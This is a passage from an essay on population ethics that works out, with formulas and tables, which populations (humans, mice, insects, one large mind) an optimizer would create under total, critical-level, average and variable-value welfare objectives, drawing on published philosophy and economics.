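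This is a reason not to infer hidden goals from a model's answers about lives and animals. It is much weaker evidence about how an agent built to maximize total welfare would behave, because that agent would act on the objective by design.

### What people want from a population

Surveys give some idea of whether someone who writes a total-welfare objective would want a vast population of lives barely worth living. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine experiments with a total of 5,776 participants.

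In one of these, participants compared two civilizations whose members were equally happy, with lives full of "bliss and joy". One civilization was ten times the size of the other. Participants rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference.

| Comparison | Average answer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 people | 5.12 |
| 1 million or 10 million people | 4.33 |
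| 1 billion or 10 billion people | 3.71 |

On the total view, the larger civilization is ten times as good in every row, but participants slightly preferred one billion people to ten billion. When asked for the ideal size of a happy civilization, their median answer was 1.5 million. Caviola and colleagues told them there would be no overcrowding or shortage of resources and excluded those who didn't accept this, but some still mentioned crowding in their comments. The question also didn't specify whether other people existed elsewhere, so 1.5 million may not be the total number of humans they wanted.

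Another experiment gave both populations the same total happiness. Participants chose, for example, between 4,000 people at level 60 and 6,000 at level 40, and they clearly preferred the smaller, happier population. Only 47 percent recognized that the totals were equal, but the preference remained when the researchers excluded everyone who got the arithmetic wrong.

The participants thought that adding one happy person would improve a world of 10 billion people with neutral lives, though less than it would improve an empty world. Many people may therefore accept the additions that lead toward Z and still dislike Z itself.

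Reinstein, who summarized two expert evaluations of the research, calls it a strong start but thinks it needs follow-up before we can be reasonably confident about what people in general believe. The two comparisons described above also involved happy humans, not barely worthwhile lives or mice. Still, someone who asks for more total welfare but hesitates over ten billion blissful people probably doesn't have 240 trillion mice in mind.

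She might change her mind if she thought about it longer. In a further experiment, Caviola and colleagues told some participants to follow their first reaction and others to think hard before choosing between a higher total and a higher average. The second group gave more weight to the total in every comparison, but in three of the five comparisons between happy populations, their mean answer still favored the population with the higher average.

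## What a critical-level objective selects

An author who wants neither Z nor a world of mice could keep most of the total view but raise the bar that a life must clear before it improves the world. The economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson proposed this in 1984. Their view, as Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2025) set it out in *The structure of critical sets*, ranks populations by adding up the differences between each welfare level and a fixed critical level, a:

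Value = (w₁ − a) + (w₂ − a) + … + (wₙ − a) = total welfare − a × n

Adding a life with welfare above the critical level a raises the total value, and adding one at exactly a leaves it unchanged. Adding a life between zero and a lowers the total, even though that life is worth living. The total view is the special case where a is zero. If a is 1, two trillion lives at level 1 have a value of zero, while ten billion lives at level 100 have a value of 990 billion, so the repugnant conclusion no longer follows.

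### The best population of one kind

An agent that shares R units of resources equally among N beings now maximizes N × (u(R/N) − a). Each extra being has to make up for the deduction of a as well as for the resources she takes from the others, so the Sidgwick–Meade rule becomes

u(c) − a = c × u′(c)

On the graph of welfare against resources, the steepest line now starts at height a on the vertical axis instead of at the origin. With the logarithmic curve, the rule gives ln c = 1 + a, so c = e^(1+a).

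| Critical level | Resources each | People when R = 100 | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.72 | 36.8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.48 | 22.3 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 13.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 20.1 | 5.0 | 3 |
| 3 | 54.6 | 1.8 | 4 |

On the logarithmic curve, everyone lives exactly one welfare unit above the critical level, whatever that level is. Raising the level by 1 cuts the population by nearly two thirds. Above about 4.6, even one person with all 100 units of resources would fall short, so the agent would create nobody. With enough resources, it would create people, because the logarithmic curve has no upper limit. On the curve 1 − c^(−s), no life can exceed level 1, so if the critical level is 1 or more, the agent would create nobody however many resources it had.

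The change matters most on the square-root curve, where a total-welfare optimizer creates as many people as it can. With a critical level a, the best share of resources per person is 4a², which gives each person a welfare level of 2a. If a is 1, the agent stops at 25 people with a welfare level of 2. If a is 0.01, it creates 250,000 people at level 0.02, which is hardly better than Z. On a flatter curve, u(c) = c^0.1, people end up only 11 percent above the critical level. The critical level therefore limits the population, but people's quality of life may depend almost entirely on the value the author picked for it.

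The ranking has its own version of the repugnant conclusion, with lives slightly above the critical level a rather than slightly above zero. If a is 1, more than 99 trillion lives at level 1.01 are better than ten billion at level 100. Thornley's *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* describes two lives that differ only by two hangnails' worth of pain, one just above the critical level and one just below. Enough lives of the first kind are better than any population of wonderful lives, and enough of the second kind are worse than any population of awful lives. An agent that slightly misjudged how good these lives were could therefore fill the world with beings it should have prevented, or make the opposite mistake.

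### Mice, humans and the length of a life

When the agent can choose among kinds of beings, it picks the one with the highest value of

(welfare level − a) ÷ resources per life

By O'Brien's figures, a good human life has a welfare level of 100 and a mouse life has a level of 0.625, and the human eats 24,000 times as much over a lifetime. The table compares what each species would contribute if it got all 24 million units of food.

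| Critical level | Value of 1,000 humans | Value of 24 million mice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 15,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 99,500 | 3,000,000 |
| 0.6 | 99,400 | 600,000 |
| 0.62 | 99,380 | 120,000 |
| 0.63 | 99,370 | −120,000 |
| 1 | 99,000 | −9,000,000 |

The two are equal when a is about 0.621, which is more than 99 percent of the welfare in a mouse's life. The agent creates only mice if a is below that point and only humans if it is above. The turning point also depends on the estimate of mouse welfare. If a mouse had a third of a human's welfare range instead of a quarter, its life would be worth 0.83, and an agent with a = 0.7 would create only mice instead of only humans.

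She could leave a wide margin and set a at 10, far above any mouse's lifetime welfare, but the objective might still not select humans. O'Brien mentions in a footnote that small animals with longer lives might have fairly high lifetime welfare. An animal exactly like a mouse except that it lives for 40 years would have a lifetime welfare of 12.5 and eat 20 units of food, so it would contribute 0.125 per unit after the deduction. That is about 33 times the 0.00375 a human contributes, so the objective would select the long-lived animals over humans.

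They win because the formula subtracts *a* once per life, however long the life is. For the same reason, a digital mind that stays euphoric for a thousand years is now better than 365,000 one-day minds with the same total pleasure, because the objective deducts *a* once instead of 365,000 times. It therefore matters what counts as a single life. Thornley argues in *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term* that this is a reason to prefer the total view. An optimizer could also exploit it. If a few shared memories were enough to join ten short lives into one, the optimizer could avoid nine deductions by adding the memories, even if they did nobody any good.

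### Good lives that count against the world

Any critical level above zero leads to the sadistic conclusion, which the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius described in 2000. Suppose the critical level is 1. Adding one life at level −100 lowers the value by 101, while adding 203 lives at level 0.5 lowers it by 101.5. So under this objective, it is better to add one life of terrible suffering than 203 lives worth living. If the suffering is worse, the same result holds with more lives at level 0.5.

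An agent starting with an empty world would avoid both additions, since it could create nobody or only people above the critical level. The sadistic conclusion affects its behaviour when some lives below that level will exist whatever it does, which is normally the case because of small animals. The forum post *Reducing existential risks or wild animal suffering?* cites estimates of 10^17 to 10^19 insects and 10^13 to 10^15 fish alive today.

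Suppose there are 10^18 insects and, generously, that each has a life slightly worth living, at level 0.0001. Suppose also that the critical level is only 0.01, about the welfare in three days of a good human life.

| | Lives | Welfare level | Total welfare | Value when a = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10^10 | 100 | 10^12 | about 10^12 |
| Insects | 10^18 | 0.0001 | 10^14 | −9.9 × 10^15 |

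The critical level makes almost no difference to humanity's contribution. But the insects, which contributed a hundred times as much as humanity on the total view, now subtract nearly ten thousand times as much as humanity adds. Preventing about 0.01 percent of them from existing would be worth as much as every human life. These figures cover only one generation of insects, and there will be many more.

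Killing a living insect doesn't undo the deduction, because the sum already includes its life. It only removes the welfare the insect had left. The agent would therefore rather sterilize happy insects than kill them, if the costs were the same. But killing an insect also prevents its future offspring, and preventing each one adds 0.0099 to the total, far more than the 0.00005 or so lost by killing an insect halfway through its life, so the agent would use poison if it were cheaper than sterilization.

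A total-welfare optimizer would have to find out whether insects' lives are worth living, because the answer determines whether adding insects raises or lowers total welfare. With a critical level of 0.01, the answer hardly matters, because an insect at welfare level 0.0001 counts for −0.0099 and one at −0.0001 counts for −0.0101.

The same forum post suggests making the view more flexible by letting individuals choose their own critical levels, with zero as the minimum. A commenter objects that beings who are glad to exist will choose low levels, so a future full of them would be about as valuable as it is on the total view. The commenter also expects that selection, or people choosing the features of their descendants, could produce such beings. An optimizer that designed its own population could deliberately create minds that set their levels at zero, which would restore the total-welfare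 objective the author was trying to avoid.

### One level for every species, or one for each

Blackorby and Donaldson, who developed the critical-level view, considered animals early on in *Pigs and Guinea Pigs* (1992). Farming and research create animals who would otherwise never have existed. Blackorby and Donaldson evaluate this using ethical criteria that depend on both the animals' well-being and their numbers. They conclude that unregulated markets produce too many food animals even when raising them is morally acceptable.

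Williamson (2021) argues in *A New Argument Against Critical-Level Utilitarianism* that the view faces a dilemma about animals. Its defenders must choose between one critical level for all species and a separate level for each, and he thinks both choices have unacceptable results.

The figures above show the trouble with a universal level. If the level is 10, every happy mouse makes the world worse. If it is 0.3, happy mice improve the world, but so do humans whose whole lives contain slightly more welfare than a good human life has in three months. For any number of people with excellent lives, a large enough number of those humans would be better.

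With separate levels, the value of a population is

Sum of (human welfare − h) + sum of (animal welfare − m)

where h is the critical level for humans and m is the one for animals. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1997), whose *Critical-Level Utilitarianism and the Population-Ethics Dilemma* considers the numbers of both humans and other animals, assume that h is higher. Their reason is that humans care about their own past and future, whereas mice, rats and fish don't.

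Williamson replies with what he calls the flipped repugnant conclusion. Suppose the critical level is 10 for humans (h) and 0.0001 for mayflies. Ten billion people at welfare level 9.9 then have a combined value of −1 billion, although their lives are well worth living. One mayfly at level 0.0002 has a value of 0.0001, so a critical-level objective ranks it above the whole civilization.

He also shows that if m is zero, the view implies the animal repugnant conclusion, on which any population of happy humans is worse than some larger population of animals with lives barely worth living. Cato and Ishida (2022) work out exactly when this happens in *Multi-species population ethics with critical levels*. Their Proposition 1 assumes that h and m are different and that neither is negative. It has two parts:

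1. If h is higher than m, the animal repugnant conclusion follows if and only if m is zero.
2. If h is lower than m, it does not follow.

When m is zero, every animal with a life worth living adds to the total, so enough of them outweigh any human population. When m is above zero, an animal whose welfare falls between zero and m subtracts from the total, so adding more of them lowers it further.

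This makes the conclusion look easy to avoid, since any positive m is enough, however small. Cato and Ishida recognize this and describe a stronger version, in which the animals live slightly above their own critical level. This version arises whichever level is higher, though they associate it with views on which h is much higher than m. Any animals above m add value, and enough of them will outweigh any number of humans, although a higher m means that the animals need better lives.

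The human critical level, h, has almost no effect on what an optimizer with limited food chooses. If h is zero, the agent chooses humans over O'Brien's mice only when m is above 0.6208. Raising h to 50 raises that threshold only to 0.6229, because a human life uses so much food that changing its value barely changes the value per unit of food. An author who wants the agent to choose humans therefore has to set m at almost the full welfare of a happy mouse, or higher.

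A positive m creates a different problem, which Cato and Ishida call the animal sadistic conclusion: one human with a life not worth living can be better than any sufficiently large number of animals with lives worth living. For example, if h is 0.5 and m is 0.7, a person at level −100 counts for −100.5 and a happy mouse counts for −0.075, so a world containing only that person is better than one containing 1,341 happy mice. Cato and Ishida prove that views with separate levels avoid the animal repugnant conclusion if and only if they imply the animal sadistic one. The proof also covers views that give extra weight to human welfare, so the weighting can't avoid both conclusions. It could still change what an agent builds. If both levels were zero and human welfare counted more than 150 times as much as mouse welfare, humans would be a better use of food than O'Brien's mice.

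Cato and Ishida lean towards accepting the animal sadistic conclusion, partly because they find the case for a higher critical level for humans weak. A biological difference doesn't imply a moral one without a further premise, probably that a life is valuable only if it makes good use of the capacities typical of its species, so that humans have more to live up to. To test this, they imagine the Eloi, a species like humans but with much lower cognitive capacities. The Eloi would have a lower critical level, so at some welfare levels it would be good to create an Eloi but bad to create an equally well-off human. Cato and Ishida find this very implausible. In *Towards A Multispecies Population Ethics*, Kyllönen also ties an individual threshold to the species, basing it on what flourishing is for that kind of organism, and adds another threshold for whole populations.

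O'Brien's rejection of speciesism rules out separate levels altogether, since it makes a human and a mouse at the same welfare level interchangeable.

### Putting humans first

Cato and Ishida's alternative avoids both animal conclusions. It first compares two worlds by their human populations alone, using the critical-level formula. It compares the animals, again with a critical level, only if the two human populations have exactly equal value. This is called a lexical ordering because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

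Under this ordering, no number of animals can outweigh humans who live above their critical level, so the animal repugnant conclusion does not follow. The animal sadistic conclusion does not follow either, because a person with a life not worth living has negative value, while a world without humans has a human value of zero, so the world of happy animals is better. A remark at the end of the paper's appendix suggests that the animal sadistic conclusion returns when h is positive, but this contradicts the proof. The ordinary sadistic conclusion among humans remains, since comparisons between human populations work as before.

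The ordering would be much more extreme as an instruction to an optimizer than it looks. Two plans will almost never have exactly the same human value, so animal welfare would almost never affect the agent's choice. It would accept any amount of animal suffering to spare one person a slight headache. Farm animals and wild animals would survive only where they were useful or pleasant to humans, or where nobody had a use for the land.

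Cato and Ishida expect the charge of speciesism. They reply that priority over whales may be wrong, but priority over insects might be justifiable, and the ordering could apply only to species like insects. This restriction is reasonable but weakens the protection, because an optimizer can still replace humans with mice if humans have lexical priority over insects but not over mice. Cato and Ishida also point out that a lower critical level for humans than for animals is open to the same charge. *Multi-species Population Ethics with Critical Levels* (2024), the version published in *Erkenntnis*, keeps both the dilemma and the lexical alternative, and still counts speciesism as a problem for the latter.

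### Critical levels in a growing economy

In the calculations so far, the agent chooses a population once, with a fixed stock of resources. Renström and Spataro, in *The Optimum Growth Rate for Population under Critical-Level Utilitarism*, study a planner who decides how fast a human population should grow while people work, consume and build up capital. The growth rate has a maximum, because there is a biological limit on how many children people can have, and a minimum, because some accidental births will happen and the planner may not remove anyone. The planner gives less weight to later generations.

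On the total view, the population should always grow at the maximum rate. On the average view, growth should settle at the minimum rate, because the objective doesn't count the number of people and each newcomer only spreads the capital more thinly. A critical level between two positive thresholds gives a growth rate between these limits. If the critical level is below the lower threshold, the planner ends up with the same growth rate as on the total view, and if it is above the upper threshold, with the same rate as on the average view.

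The result for the total view depends on Renström and Spataro's assumption that someone who consumes nothing has a welfare level of zero. They also assume that extra consumption brings diminishing returns. The square-root curve meets both assumptions, but with a curve like the logarithmic one, maximum growth would no longer be guaranteed.

With an intermediate critical level, the economy settles where

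u(c) − a = u′(c) × (c − what one more worker adds to output)

This is the Sidgwick–Meade rule for people who produce resources, with the critical level deducted from the newcomer's welfare. If she produces more than she consumes, the right side is negative, and the planner may add her even if her life is below the critical level. Renström and Spataro note that it can even be worth creating people whose lives are not worth living, because of what they produce for everyone else.

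In the long run, better technology makes the population grow faster and lowers each person's consumption. A more productive newcomer takes less from the others, so the planner adds people whose own lives are closer to the critical level. The same effect appears in a simpler setting with the square-root curve, a fixed stock of resources and a critical level of 1. The best welfare level is then 2 if newcomers produce nothing, 1.71 if each produces half a unit, and 1.5 if each produces three quarters of a unit.

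The planner also sets population growth at an extreme before moving to its moderate long-run rate. If there is too little capital per person, it holds growth at the minimum until capital has caught up, then switches to the long-run rate all at once. If there is too much, it starts with growth at the maximum.

### Ranges instead of a single level

Many people think that adding a person to the world is often neither good nor bad, at many different welfare levels, but with a single critical level this is true only of lives at exactly that level. A critical range replaces the level with an interval, and one population is better than another only if it scores higher whichever level in the interval is used as the critical level.

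Thornley compares one life at level 5 with three lives at level 2. If the critical level a is 0, the values are 5 and 6, so the three lives are better. If a is 4, the values are 1 and −6, so the single life is better. On a view with a range of critical levels from 0 to 4, the two populations are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher John Broome defends a view of this kind but thinks it is indeterminate which population is better.

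A range of critical levels that starts at zero avoids both the repugnant and the sadistic conclusions as claims about what is better. A vast population of barely worthwhile lives is not better than a smaller population of excellent ones, because it does worse when the critical level is at the top of the range. A life of suffering is not better than many lives worth living, because it does worse when the level is zero. But the life of suffering may not be worse either, since with a range from 0 to 4, one life at −100 is incomparable with a hundred lives at level 1.

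An optimizer needs something to maximize, but a range of critical levels often gives it no single best option. On the logarithmic curve with 100 units of resources and a range from 0 to 1, every population from 14 to 37 people is incomparable with every other. With the same range and O'Brien's figures, a thousand humans, 24 million mice, and every division of the food between the two species are all incomparable with one another. The author would have to supply a rule for choosing among such options. Without one, the outcome could depend on something as arbitrary as the order in which the agent considered them.

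She might tell the agent to leave the world as it is unless it finds something better. That would be fairly safe, though the agent would pass up many changes she might have liked. Telling it only to avoid making things worse would be far more dangerous. Suppose the critical levels range from 0 to 4 and the world contains one person at level 20. The agent lowers that person to −1,000 and adds 511 people at level 2. At a critical level of 4 the new world is far worse, but at zero the total has risen from 20 to 22, so the new world does not count as worse overall. Broome calls this kind of neutrality greedy, because lives that are supposed to count for nothing can cancel out any amount of harm. Some philosophers who favour ranges accept this result.

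The ranking also depends on whether the rule uses a critical band or a critical range, which Bossert and colleagues distinguish but writers often treat as the same thing. With a band, one population needs only to be at least as good as another at every level in the interval, while a range requires it to be better at every level. If the interval runs from 0 to 4 inclusive, adding a life at exactly 4 is an improvement under the band but not under the range. In *Population ethics with thresholds* (2025), Bossert and colleagues propose another incomplete ranking, which uses a single critical level but can require one population to beat another by a margin that depends on how much they differ in size. With a positive margin, a narrow win is not enough, and an optimizer is again left with several unranked options.

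## What average and variable-value objectives select

On a critical-level view, enough lives just above the critical level outrank any population of excellent lives. Giving population size less weight can prevent this. Average views give it no weight, and variable-value views give it less and less as the population grows. Tarsney and Thomas, in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call both kinds of view non-additive because the value of a world is not the sum of what each life contributes. The value a new life adds depends on who else exists, so the calculations here start from an empty world and leave out existing animals.

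### One very well-off being

If N beings share R units of resources equally, their average welfare is u(R/N). As long as more resources always bring more welfare, the average is highest when N is 1, because each extra being leaves less for the others. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, reach the same result in a simple model of the best population size. With 100 units, the one being has a welfare level of 4.6 on the logarithmic curve and 10 on the square-root curve. The best population size is the same on both curves, although the shape of the curve greatly affected what a total-welfare optimizer selected.

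An agent that maximizes average welfare will accept a much smaller population for a tiny gain in the average. Suppose a person with c units of resources has welfare u(c) = 1 − 1/c, which is always below 1. If 100 units are divided equally, ten people would each have a welfare level of 0.90, two would each have 0.98, and one would have 0.99, so the agent creates only one person.

A person living alone might be miserable, so suppose company adds 3(1 − 1/N) to everyone's welfare on the logarithmic curve. This adds nothing for a person living alone and almost 3 for each member of a large group. The best population is then three people at a welfare level of 5.5. If people had a stronger need for company or for other people's work, the best group would be larger, but the agent would still stop adding people as soon as newcomers lowered the average.

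By O'Brien's figures, 24 million units of food can support 1,000 humans at level 100 or 24 million mice at level 0.625. The average view favours the humans. It also rules out mixtures, since adding one mouse to a world with one human would lower the average from 100 to about 50. If food beyond 24,000 units doesn't improve a human's life, one human and a thousand humans are equally good. If extra resources improve it even slightly, an agent maximizing average welfare creates only one human.

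The one being doesn't have to be human. The agent looks for the highest welfare level that any being could reach with all the available resources, however inefficiently it used them. This favours enormous minds and very long lives. If welfare kept rising with resources to the power of about 0.22, as O'Brien's figures suggest, a mind that used as many resources as a million people would be only about 20 times as well off as one person, but the agent would still create it instead of the million people.

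The best-known argument for the average view comes from the economist John Harsanyi. As Friedman explains, Harsanyi imagined people choosing a moral rule without knowing whose life they would live. If they had an equal chance of being anyone, they would want the highest average welfare. But this assumes the person choosing is certain to exist. Suppose there are M possible people, of whom N will exist, and not existing counts as zero. The chance of existing is N/M, and the expected welfare is N/M times the average, which equals total welfare divided by M. Since M is fixed, the person would choose the total view.

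Another attraction of the average view is that it can accommodate the neutrality many people feel about creating happy people. Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, argues that a version of the view captures this feeling better than the claim that populations of different sizes are incomparable. He finds that version problematic too, and suggests a form of the total view that avoids the repugnant conclusion.

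### Averaging over lives or over moments

"Average welfare" can mean several things, because welfare is spread over time as well as over people. Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, distinguishes six theories that use an average. They differ in whether they average across people, times or both, and in which calculation comes first.

A small example shows how much this matters to an optimizer. Suppose a person's welfare for a year is the logarithm of the number of units of resources they get that year, so a year with one unit is neutral. The optimizer has 100 units to use across the whole of history, and the shortest possible life is one year.

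| Method | What the agent creates |
|---|---|
| Add up each life, then average across lives | One person who lives for 37 years at about level 1 |
| Average across the people alive each year, then add up the years | One person at a time for 37 years, at about level 1 |
| Average over the years in each life, then average across lives | One person who lives for one year at level 4.6 |
| Average across the people alive each year, then average over the years | One person who lives for one year at level 4.6 |
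| Average over the years in each life, then add up the lives | 37 people who each live for one year, at any time |
| Add up the people alive each year, then average over the years | 37 people who all live in the same year |

The first method is the average view as population ethicists usually define it. It limits the number of people, but within a life it works like the total view. If each year's welfare follows a square-root curve, the agent would stretch the one life over as many years as possible, each barely worth living. Hurka notes that this method implies something like the repugnant conclusion within a single life, while adding up yearly averages implies something like it for the length of history.

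Averaging over time as well avoids this, but it has a serious drawback. Hurka imagines a man who has enjoyed 1,000 units of happiness every year and will enjoy 900 a year from now on. No one today enjoys more than 10 a year. If only his yearly average matters, he should die now, because the years ahead would lower it.

### Lives below the average

Whichever average the objective uses, anyone below it lowers it. In the world A+ from the mere-addition argument, ten people are at level 100 and ten are at level 20. The average is 60, and it would be 100 if the second group had never existed. In any population where people are not all equally well off, preventing the lives below the average raises it, which may leave other lives below the new average. If the agent keeps going, only the best-off people remain.

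Sider (1991), in *Might Theory X Be a Theory of Diminishing Marginal Value?*, uses an example of Parfit's in which Adam and Eve, both at welfare level 100, could create a hundred people at level 99. On the average view, this would be wrong because it would lower the average to about 99.02. Hurka describes a similar case in which past lives contained 100,000 units of happiness each, but the climate has changed and future lives will contain only 90,000. That is still 90 times as many as the best lives today contain, yet the average view implies that people should stop having children and let humanity die out to keep the average up.

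Adding people can lower average welfare even when everyone benefits. In a comment on the blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010), a reader imagines that people could greatly improve their lives by creating simulated people, who would live for only 20 years but be very glad of the chance to live. If, for example, ten billion humans rose from welfare level 100 to 110 and ten billion simulated people lived at level 25, the average would fall from 100 to 67.5, so an average-welfare optimizer would not create the simulated people.

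A common objection is that the average view requires killing people who are less happy than average. Hurka names seven writers who have made it, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer, but it doesn't apply to every version of the view. If the objective averages over the people alive at each moment, then in a world where everyone else enjoys 1,000 units a year, it favors killing someone who enjoys 900. If it averages over whole lives, her life still counts after she dies, and killing her only makes that life worse.

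For example, suppose two people would have lifetime welfare levels of 100 and 60. Killing the second halfway through her life leaves her with 30, and the average falls from 80 to 65. *Killing and Average Utility* defends averaging lifetime welfare on these grounds. This removes the reason to kill someone just to raise the average. But the average would have been 100 if the second person had never been born, so the agent still has a reason to prevent lives like hers. The agent also has no objection to killing her if someone else would gain more from her resources than she would lose.

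Hurka also replies, in a later paper that the post quotes, that a theory of population was never meant to be the whole of morality and needs separate rules, including one against killing. The post objects that someone who accepted this reply could not kill happy people of below-average welfare but could hope that lightning would strike them, since their deaths would still look like good news. For an optimizer, a rule against killing blocks only one way of raising the average. The agent can still prevent births, and if it starts from an empty world, there is nobody to kill, so the rule does not limit which population it creates.

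The average could also include only some welfare. Counting only future welfare would stop past lives from giving the agent a reason to end humanity, but, as Hurka notes, it brings back the reason to kill. If three people have 60, 60 and 30 units of welfare ahead of them, killing the third raises the average from 50 to 60. Counting only humans would stop a mouse from lowering the average but also remove any reason to care how the mouse lived. Neither restriction makes the agent create more than one person in an empty world.

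Average objectives are most troubling when the average is negative. The Stanford entry on the repugnant conclusion compares one person who lives in constant torture with millions whose lives are only slightly less bad. Suppose someone lives at level −100 and the agent adds a million people at level −99. The average rises to about −99, which counts as an improvement, even though total welfare falls from −100 to about −99 million. Asheim and Zuber rule this out with the principle that adding a life not worth living always makes things worse. An average-maximizing agent would create happy people or help the first person instead if it could, but if its only choice was whether to add the million, it would add them.

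### Letting extra lives count for less

Numbers do seem to matter when there are very few people. The Stanford entry gives the example of Noah, who had a much stronger reason to have children after the Flood than people have today. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) sets out principles on which adding people has more value when the population is small than when it is large. According to Sider, Hurka compares this with how people go to great lengths to save the last few members of an endangered species.

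The economist Yew-Kwang Ng gave the idea a simple formula in what he called Theory X′ (1989), after Parfit's name, Theory X, for the theory that would solve the problems of population ethics:

Value = f(N) × average welfare level

Here f rises with the number of lives, N, but each extra life raises it by less than the one before. The theory would be the total view if f(N) equaled N, and the average view if f were constant. Ng didn't adopt the theory. He thought people should accept the repugnant conclusion.

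Bossert, Cato and Kamaga explain in *Revisiting variable-value population principles* (2021) that this formula avoids the repugnant conclusion if and only if f has an upper limit. If the limit is 1, no number of lives at level 0.01 can be worth more than 0.01. Armstrong's logarithm has no upper limit, so it does not avoid the repugnant conclusion.

One function with a ceiling of 1 is

f(N) = 1 − e^(−N/10)

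The first life raises f by about 0.095, and each later one raises it by about 90 percent as much as the life before. On the logarithmic welfare curve, the agent maximizes

(1 − e^(−N/10)) × ln(R/N)

With 100 units, the best population is 13 people with 7.7 units each. The first column of this table gives the available resources, and the others give the population each objective selects.

| Resources | Average view | Variable-value view | Total view |
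|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 person at 4.6 | 13 people at 2.0 | 37 people at 1.0 |
| 1 million | 1 person at 13.8 | 36 people at 10.2 | 368,000 people at 1.0 |
| 1 trillion | 1 person at 27.6 | 47 people at 23.8 | 368 billion people at 1.0 |

The variable-value view looks like a sensible compromise with 100 units of resources, but as resources grow, the agent spends nearly all of them on making a few dozen people better off. A population of 36 already provides 97 percent of the most that population size can contribute to value, so creating more people would add very little. For the same reason, the view ranks a hundred people at welfare level 100 above ten billion at level 99.9.

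The formula can also be read as a critical level that moves. If A is the average welfare level and f′(N) is the slope of f, adding a life is an improvement when its welfare level is above roughly

A × (1 − N × f′(N) / f(N))

When the average is 100, this level is about 10 in a population of two, 42 in a population of ten and 97 in a population of fifty. On this view, Adam and Eve should therefore have their hundred children, but fifty people at level 100 should not create someone at level 90. Because the level is above zero, the view also implies the sadistic conclusion. Bossert and colleagues prove the same for a much wider class of variable-value views that avoid the repugnant conclusion, provided that a small unequal group makes almost no difference once enough equally well-off people have joined it.

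If f also applies to terrible lives, a hundred people at level −100 have a value of −99.995 and ten billion have a value of −100, so once the first hundred exist, the agent would do almost nothing to prevent the rest. The author could instead count every bad life in full. But suppose happy lives add at most 1,000 in total and each miserable life subtracts 1. A world with a million very happy people and one miserable person is then worth up to 999, while a world with 1,001 times as many of each is worth at most −1. The Stanford entry calls this a version of the absurd conclusion, since enlarging a good population in the same proportions eventually makes it bad.

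### How quickly the ceiling comes into play

The number 10 in the formula was arbitrary. Let f(N) = 1 − e^(−N/K), so that K lives reach about 63 percent of the ceiling. The larger K is, the larger the population can grow before extra lives stop adding much value. With a million units of resources and the logarithmic curve, the best population ranges from a few dozen people to nearly as many as on the total view, depending on K.

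| K | Best population | Welfare level |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36 | 10.2 |
| 1,000 | about 2,900 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | about 129,000 | 2.0 |
| 10 million | about 361,000 | 1.0 |

The ranking depends on what share of the ceiling each population has reached, not on the height of the ceiling itself. Doubling f for every N doubles the value of every population and leaves their order unchanged.

This also decides between humans and mice. A mouse has a 160th of a human's lifetime welfare. 1,000 humans are therefore better than 24 million mice if f(1,000) is more than a 160th of f(24 million), which is true when K is below about 160,000. But the agent can also create a mixture of the two, which is often better than either species alone.

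| K | Humans | Mice | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 997 | about 65,000 | 2.1 |
| 1 million | about 786 | about 5.1 million | 0.64 |
| 10 million | 0 | 24 million | 0.625 |

The second row shows how an optimizer could exploit the formula. The 65,000 mice eat less than three humans do, but they make the population 66 times larger. This multiplies f by about 49 and divides average welfare by about 47, so the value rises slightly. The humans produce most of the welfare, and the mice raise the count using little food. Adding mice starts to raise the value when K reaches about 80,000, and the optimal population contains no humans once K reaches about 3.4 million.

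Hurka's example of endangered species suggests a different formula, with a separate f for each species. With K at 10 for both, the agent would create 999 humans and 24,000 mice. Losing the thousandth human lowers the total value by practically nothing, because f for humans is already practically at its ceiling, and the mice add 0.625. The agent would have the same reason to add a small population of every other species that could live well on little food.

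*Calibrating variable-value population ethics* (Spears and Stefánsson 2021) offers a way to judge how quickly the value of extra lives should fall as the population grows. Adding one person who lives very well by present standards, such as a professor in a rich country, surely shouldn't make the world worse. But if humanity has a long and wonderful future, the professor's welfare will be far below the average for all of history, and the total population will be enormous. On a variable-value view, adding the professor is then an improvement only if the number of people still matters a great deal in a population of that size.

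Suppose ten trillion people will ever live, and their average welfare will be ten times the professor's. K must then be at least 48 trillion, by the formula for the moving critical level. An agent with such a large K would behave much like a total-welfare optimizer. If it had enough food for ten billion humans or 240 trillion mice, it would create only mice.

Spears and Stefánsson's general argument applies to any f that rises by less and less. In the same example, every such f must make ten trillion lives at level 1 better than ten billion at a level of nearly 10. If future people will be a hundred times as well off as the professor, the ten trillion lives must be better even than ten billion at level 90. The view still avoids the repugnant conclusion, which concerns every possible population of excellent lives, but it accepts many particular cases that seem just as repugnant. Someone who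 doesn't share these expectations about the future, or who is willing to say that the professor makes the world worse, can choose a smaller K.

### Sider's geometrism

On the average view and in Ng's formula, adding a life worth living can make the world worse. Sider illustrates this with a hermit who never affects anyone else. Creating him lowers the average if the ancient Egyptians lived much better lives than his and raises it if they lived in misery, so whether it is right to create him depends on ancient history. The philosopher James Hudson had argued that every compromise between the total and average views would face this objection.

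Sider answers with a counterexample, which he calls geometrism. It ranks the people with lives worth living from best off to worst off, and gives each a smaller weight than the one before. If their welfare levels are u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and r is a number slightly above 1, their value is

u₁ + u₂/r + u₃/r² + …

The welfare of people with lives not worth living goes into a separate sum, which starts with the worst off. If everyone has the same positive welfare level u, the value cannot exceed u × r/(r − 1), so the repugnant conclusion doesn't follow.

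Adding a life worth living always raises the value. The newcomer takes a place in the order and moves everyone below her down by one. Each place from hers onwards then belongs to someone at least as well off as its previous holder, and the sum gains one positive term at the end.

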